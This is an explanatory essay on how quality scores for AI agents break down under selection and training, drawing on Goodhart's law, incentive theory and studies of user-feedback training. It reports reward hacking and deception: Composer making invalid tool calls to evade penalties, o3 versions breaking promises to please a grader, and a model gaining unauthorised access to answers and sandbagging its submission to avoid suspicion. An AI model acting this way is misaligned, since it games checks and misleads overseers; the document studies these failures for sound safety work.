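The company can drop version Z without any weights, because it is worse than the others on both measures. Choosing between X and Y requires a judgement about harm. One way to make that judgement openly is to set a limit first, such as two serious harms per 10,000 jobs, and then choose the highest-quality version that meets it, which here is Y. The company can still use a single score for ordinary quality, but a high score can't make up for harm above the limit. The limit is hard to verify, because showing with 95 percent confidence that a version meets it would require auditing about 15,000 randomly chosen jobs and finding no serious harm.

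## Using the score to triage, restrict or train agents

Operators use quality scores in several ways, such as rejecting a version of an agent that exceeds a harm limit. These uses differ in how strongly they push agents towards whatever raises the score.

| Use | What the score decides | What a wrong score costs | Pressure on the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing runs to review | Which runs a person reads | Some of a reviewer's time, or a missed case | None, if the results don't feed into training |
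| Watching trends | When developers investigate | A false or late alarm | Indirect: developers change the agent until the number improves |
| Restricting or paying agents | Which agents get work | The loss of a good agent, or more work for a harmful one | High scorers take over, and sellers adapt their agents |
| Training | Which behaviour becomes more common | A fault that recurs in later interactions | Direct, over a very large number of attempts |

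A signal that works well for review can fail in training. Suppose harm is rare, and harmful runs contain repeated tool calls twice as often as harmless ones. A reviewer who reads only runs with repeated calls will find about twice as many harmful runs per hour as one who reads at random. This review doesn't change how the agent behaves, so the signal stays just as useful. If the operator instead trains the agent to avoid repeated calls, it will make fewer of them whether or not it does less harm, and repeated calls may no longer help the reviewer find harmful runs.

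### Choosing what people review

The Signals study by Chen and colleagues tests the use with the least pressure. It sorts signals into seven kinds.

| Source | Signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Misalignment | The user corrects the agent or rephrases a request |
| Conversation | Stagnation | The agent gives nearly the same reply again |
| Conversation | Disengagement | The user asks for a human |
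| Conversation | Satisfaction | The user writes "that worked" |
| Execution | Failure | A search returns nothing |
| Execution | Loop | The agent repeats a call with the same inputs |
| Environment | Exhaustion | The service hits a rate limit |

The researchers took 300 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. They picked 100 at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 using the conversation and execution signals. Without knowing how each run was picked, three expert annotators decided by majority vote whether it would give a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

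| Selection | Informative | Informative among failed runs | Informative among successful runs | Informative if all groups had the same failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 76% | 41% | 54% |
| At least ten user messages | 74% | 84% | 50% | 63% |
| Signals | 82% | 96% | 67% | 78% |

Signals clearly beat random selection, but their lead over the simple length rule, 82 to 74 percent, could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Failed runs are easy to learn from, and they made up 70 percent of the runs picked by length, compared with 52 percent of those picked by signals. With the same failure rate in each group (last column), the lead grows to 15 points, about twice its standard error. This is moderate evidence that signals also find problems, such as breaches of company policy, in runs that reached the right result.

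The annotators agreed only moderately, at 0.477 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The strictest found 57 percent of the runs informative and the most lenient 74 percent. Their disagreement matters little for comparing the methods, because the same people judged all three groups, but another panel might well have reached a figure other than 82 percent.

A language model played the customers, and simulated customers may show less frustration and gratitude than real ones. The study also provides little evidence about finding good examples to copy, since only two of the 82 informative runs picked by signals were informative mainly as successes. An informative run is not necessarily a harmful one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their signals would miss a run that is fluent, unremarkable and wrong.

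### The case for a score that makes decisions

Chen and colleagues insist that signals should guide reviewers and not serve as quality scores. Yet Plano, a gateway that relays messages between users and agents, turns their signals into a score from 0 to 100. Each session starts at 50, gains points for satisfaction and loses points for trouble such as loops or a request for a human. Plano labels sessions that score below 25 "severe", and its documentation recommends alerting staff to them.

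The argument for such a score is practical. An operator with a million sessions a day has to rank them somehow, and any ranking is effectively a score. The Signals study combined its signals into a number to pick its 100 runs. An overnight alarm also has to go off before anyone has read the sessions.

A score can predict its target very well. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model at Meta to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart emoji. For ten versions of the chatbot, they compared the model's average prediction on 10,000 fixed prompts with the actual change in heart reactions. The correlation was 0.95, and probably above 0.8 even allowing for the small number of versions. Hearts were also associated with continued use. When hearts made up ten percentage points more of a user's first-day reactions,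 the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher.

Han and colleagues conclude that Meta can use the predictor, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less. This strongly supports using a score for decisions about what it predicts, but doesn't support using it for decisions about harm. Han and colleagues found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated, and that the predictor sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals because users tend not to react well to them.

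Plano's documentation describes a loop in which developers use signals to select sessions for training data, train the model on them, and then use the same signals to measure whether the new model is better. A model that learned only to avoid the patterns the rules detect would pass that test. The database migration could enter the training data as an example to imitate, because the engineer thanked the agent and the record shows only one failed run.

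### Four ways a proxy breaks under pressure

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant can arise from random error alone, because if a measured score equals the true goal plus random error, selecting extreme scores also selects for extreme errors. Suppose 200 agents are equally good and each does 20 jobs a month, of which 10 percent go wrong on average. A company that suspends every agent with five or more bad jobs in a month will suspend about nine agents through bad luck alone. After they return, they will average two bad jobs a month like all the others, so the suspensions will seem to have improved them.

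*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, says this variant seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount an extreme score. The discount may not be enough if some errors are huge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose a logging fault gives ten of 10,000 runs a perfect score regardless of quality, and no other run scores as high. The top ten are then no better than average, so selecting them achieves nothing. If those ten had perfect scores because the agent had deleted its error log, they might be worse than average, and selecting them would do harm.

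In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy beyond its tested range. Among runs of 20 to 60 steps, shorter ones may be better because the agent made fewer mistakes. But an operator who keeps choosing the version with the shortest runs may end up with an agent that transfers every customer to a human after four steps. This variant is harder to anticipate because data from ordinary runs contains no sign that the proxy will stop tracking quality.

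The causal variant occurs when an operator changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. For example, sessions in which the user asks for a human tend to go badly. If the operator removes that option from its help page, fewer users will ask, but the sessions will go at least as badly as before.

In the adversarial variant, someone with other goals exploits the measure. The seller of a coding agent might learn that a marketplace ranks agents by how rarely verifiers reject their work, and have its agent accept only trivial jobs. SWARM's scripted agents that stay near a freeze threshold are a simulated example. A trained model can come to behave the same way without any plan to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well.

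Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the damage depends on how much effort goes into raising the proxy. A training process that compares millions of attempts applies far more effort than a reviewer who picks 100 runs, and it may find weaknesses in the score that no person has noticed.

### Rewarding half of a job

Even a perfectly accurate measure can distort work if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics of this fear that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

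Suppose a contractor moves databases. The client can measure the hours spent transferring tables but not the hours spent checking that private data stays private. The value of the job is the hours of transfer multiplied by the hours of checking, so a job without any checking is worth nothing. The contractor willingly works eight hours for a fixed fee, and working T hours has a personal cost of (T − 8)²/2.

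| Payment | Transfer | Checking | Value | Cost to the contractor | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 4 hours | 4 hours | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Fee plus 2 for each hour of transfer | 10 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 2 | −2 |

With the fixed fee, the contractor doesn't mind how the eight hours are divided and follows the client's request to split them equally. With the bonus, every hour moved from checking to transfer earns 2 more, so the contractor stops checking. The contractor also works ten hours instead of eight, because until then the bonus outweighs the burden of a little more work. Even a tiny bonus would end the checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is vital in this way, the best bonus is zero.

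The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same attention. If transferring tables carefully also revealed which columns were private, a bonus for careful transfer could improve performance on both tasks.

A language model isn't paid and doesn't tire, so the result applies to training only by analogy. The limited resource is how far training can change the model, which Han and colleagues describe as an optimisation budget. They found that using more of it on hearts left less for helpfulness and safety. Leaving a signal out of the reward is the equivalent of the fixed fee. Developers then rely on what the model has already learned, which works only if it has already learned to check.

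### Training on live users' reactions

Han and colleagues first showed that their heart predictor could be used to judge releases, then made it part of the reward for training a chatbot. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. They then tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
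|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower | Lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Lower still | Lower by a similar amount |

The paper's introduction describes an increase of up to 28 percent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both fell in its own measurements. When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot also began to end its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, which may be why training favoured farewells.

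The predictor still correctly identified which version would receive more hearts, but hearts became a weaker sign of a useful answer. Before this training, a version of the chatbot could earn more hearts mainly by being more pleasant or more useful, but a chatbot that says goodbye affectionately can earn them without being either.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on signals from live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that can release a new version every five hours. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and runs tests before release. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. If those measures were also part of the reward, the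 gains show that the training worked as designed, but they are weaker evidence that the code got better.

One fault in Composer's reward was that Cursor originally discarded examples containing an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. SWARM has a similar weakness because it treats unchecked work generously.

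The other fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is often the right thing to do, so the problem was hard to recognise in any single session. Cursor noticed it because it also tracked how often Composer edited code, and then changed the reward to stop that rate from falling.

Jackson and colleagues argue that models find it harder to get away with cheating in live training than in simulations, because real users want their work done and object when it isn't. This is plausible for faults that users can see. A developer would soon notice an agent that only asks questions, but would be much less likely to notice a missing privacy column. The people listed in the table never use Cursor, so they aren't among the users who can object.

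Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking when it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of synthetic tasks. In one type of task, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature until the tests passed.

### Models that follow their grader

A model can behave well for a reason that stops applying once nobody is scoring it. A model that is honest because honesty earns reward will behave the same as one that is honest because its developers want it to be, as long as the reward favours honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores it.

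Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool in a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

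| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For a model that follows its grader, a good test result is evidence about what the model expects the test to reward. Promise-breaking fell from 24 to 9 percent in the copies that expected a reward for honesty, so an operator who ran this test only on those copies would conclude that training had made the model more honest, even though the other column shows the opposite.

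The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, and in neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Its choices between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so it is unlikely that later versions simply obeyed any instruction more readily. The shift toward the grader was weak or uncertain in some tests.

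Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the false documents may have changed the model in other ways.

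Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed agent as a grader, so a model might learn to satisfy an operator's quality score as it would any other grader. It might also avoid scoring too well. They cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An operator who reviewed only failures and suspiciously perfect runs would have missed this run.

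### Remedies and their limits

Operators can keep some signals out of training and use them only to check the result. Cursor's count of edits helped reveal a fault in the reward this way. But using such a signal to choose between versions still optimizes for it, as when a company trains 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest requests to revert its work. The pressure is much weaker than in training, but it builds up over many releases. A stricter approach is to reserve one measure for periodic checks and never use it to choose between versions.

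Random audits are hard to game if the agent can't tell which jobs auditors will read. They deter shortcuts only if the penalty is large enough to offset the low chance of detection. Suppose a shortcut earns an agent one extra point of reward, and auditors read 2 percent of jobs and recognise the shortcut 60 percent of the time. They catch 1.2 percent of shortcuts, so the penalty has to exceed about 83 points for the shortcut to lose points on average. Such rare, heavy penalties would probably make training erratic. They work better for restricting agents, because a seller could easily lose more than 83 times the gain from one shortcut if the marketplace suspends its agent.

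Delayed outcomes are closer to what the operator cares about, but they can arrive too late to train on. The addresses in the database migration leaked after four months, and an agent updated every five hours could have been replaced nearly 600 times by then. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict from a model's responses. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to help, because users will respond less often but will judge a complete result. For harms that take months to appear, an operator can still use delayed outcomes to check whether past increases in the fast score went with less harm.

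Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, discusses ways to make measures harder to exploit, including keeping them secret, choosing them at random, using several at once and deciding on them only after the work is done. He notes that secrecy can reduce fairness and trust, and that delayed rewards may motivate people less. These drawbacks matter when a marketplace restricts agents, because their sellers can reasonably ask what rule they broke. Secrecy also gives little protection in training, where a model can learn from its rewards what raises the score, without seeing the formula. Using several measures makes a loophole in any one of them less valuable, but doesn't help if they all have the same loophole.

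Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests two remedies that don't require a better score. One is to restrict what the worker may do when rewards can't guide the work well. For example, a company could bar an agent from shutting down the old server until a person has compared the two databases. The other is to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A company could reward the migrating agent for speed and passing tests, and give the privacy check to a person or a second agent whose reward doesn't depend on finishing the migration.
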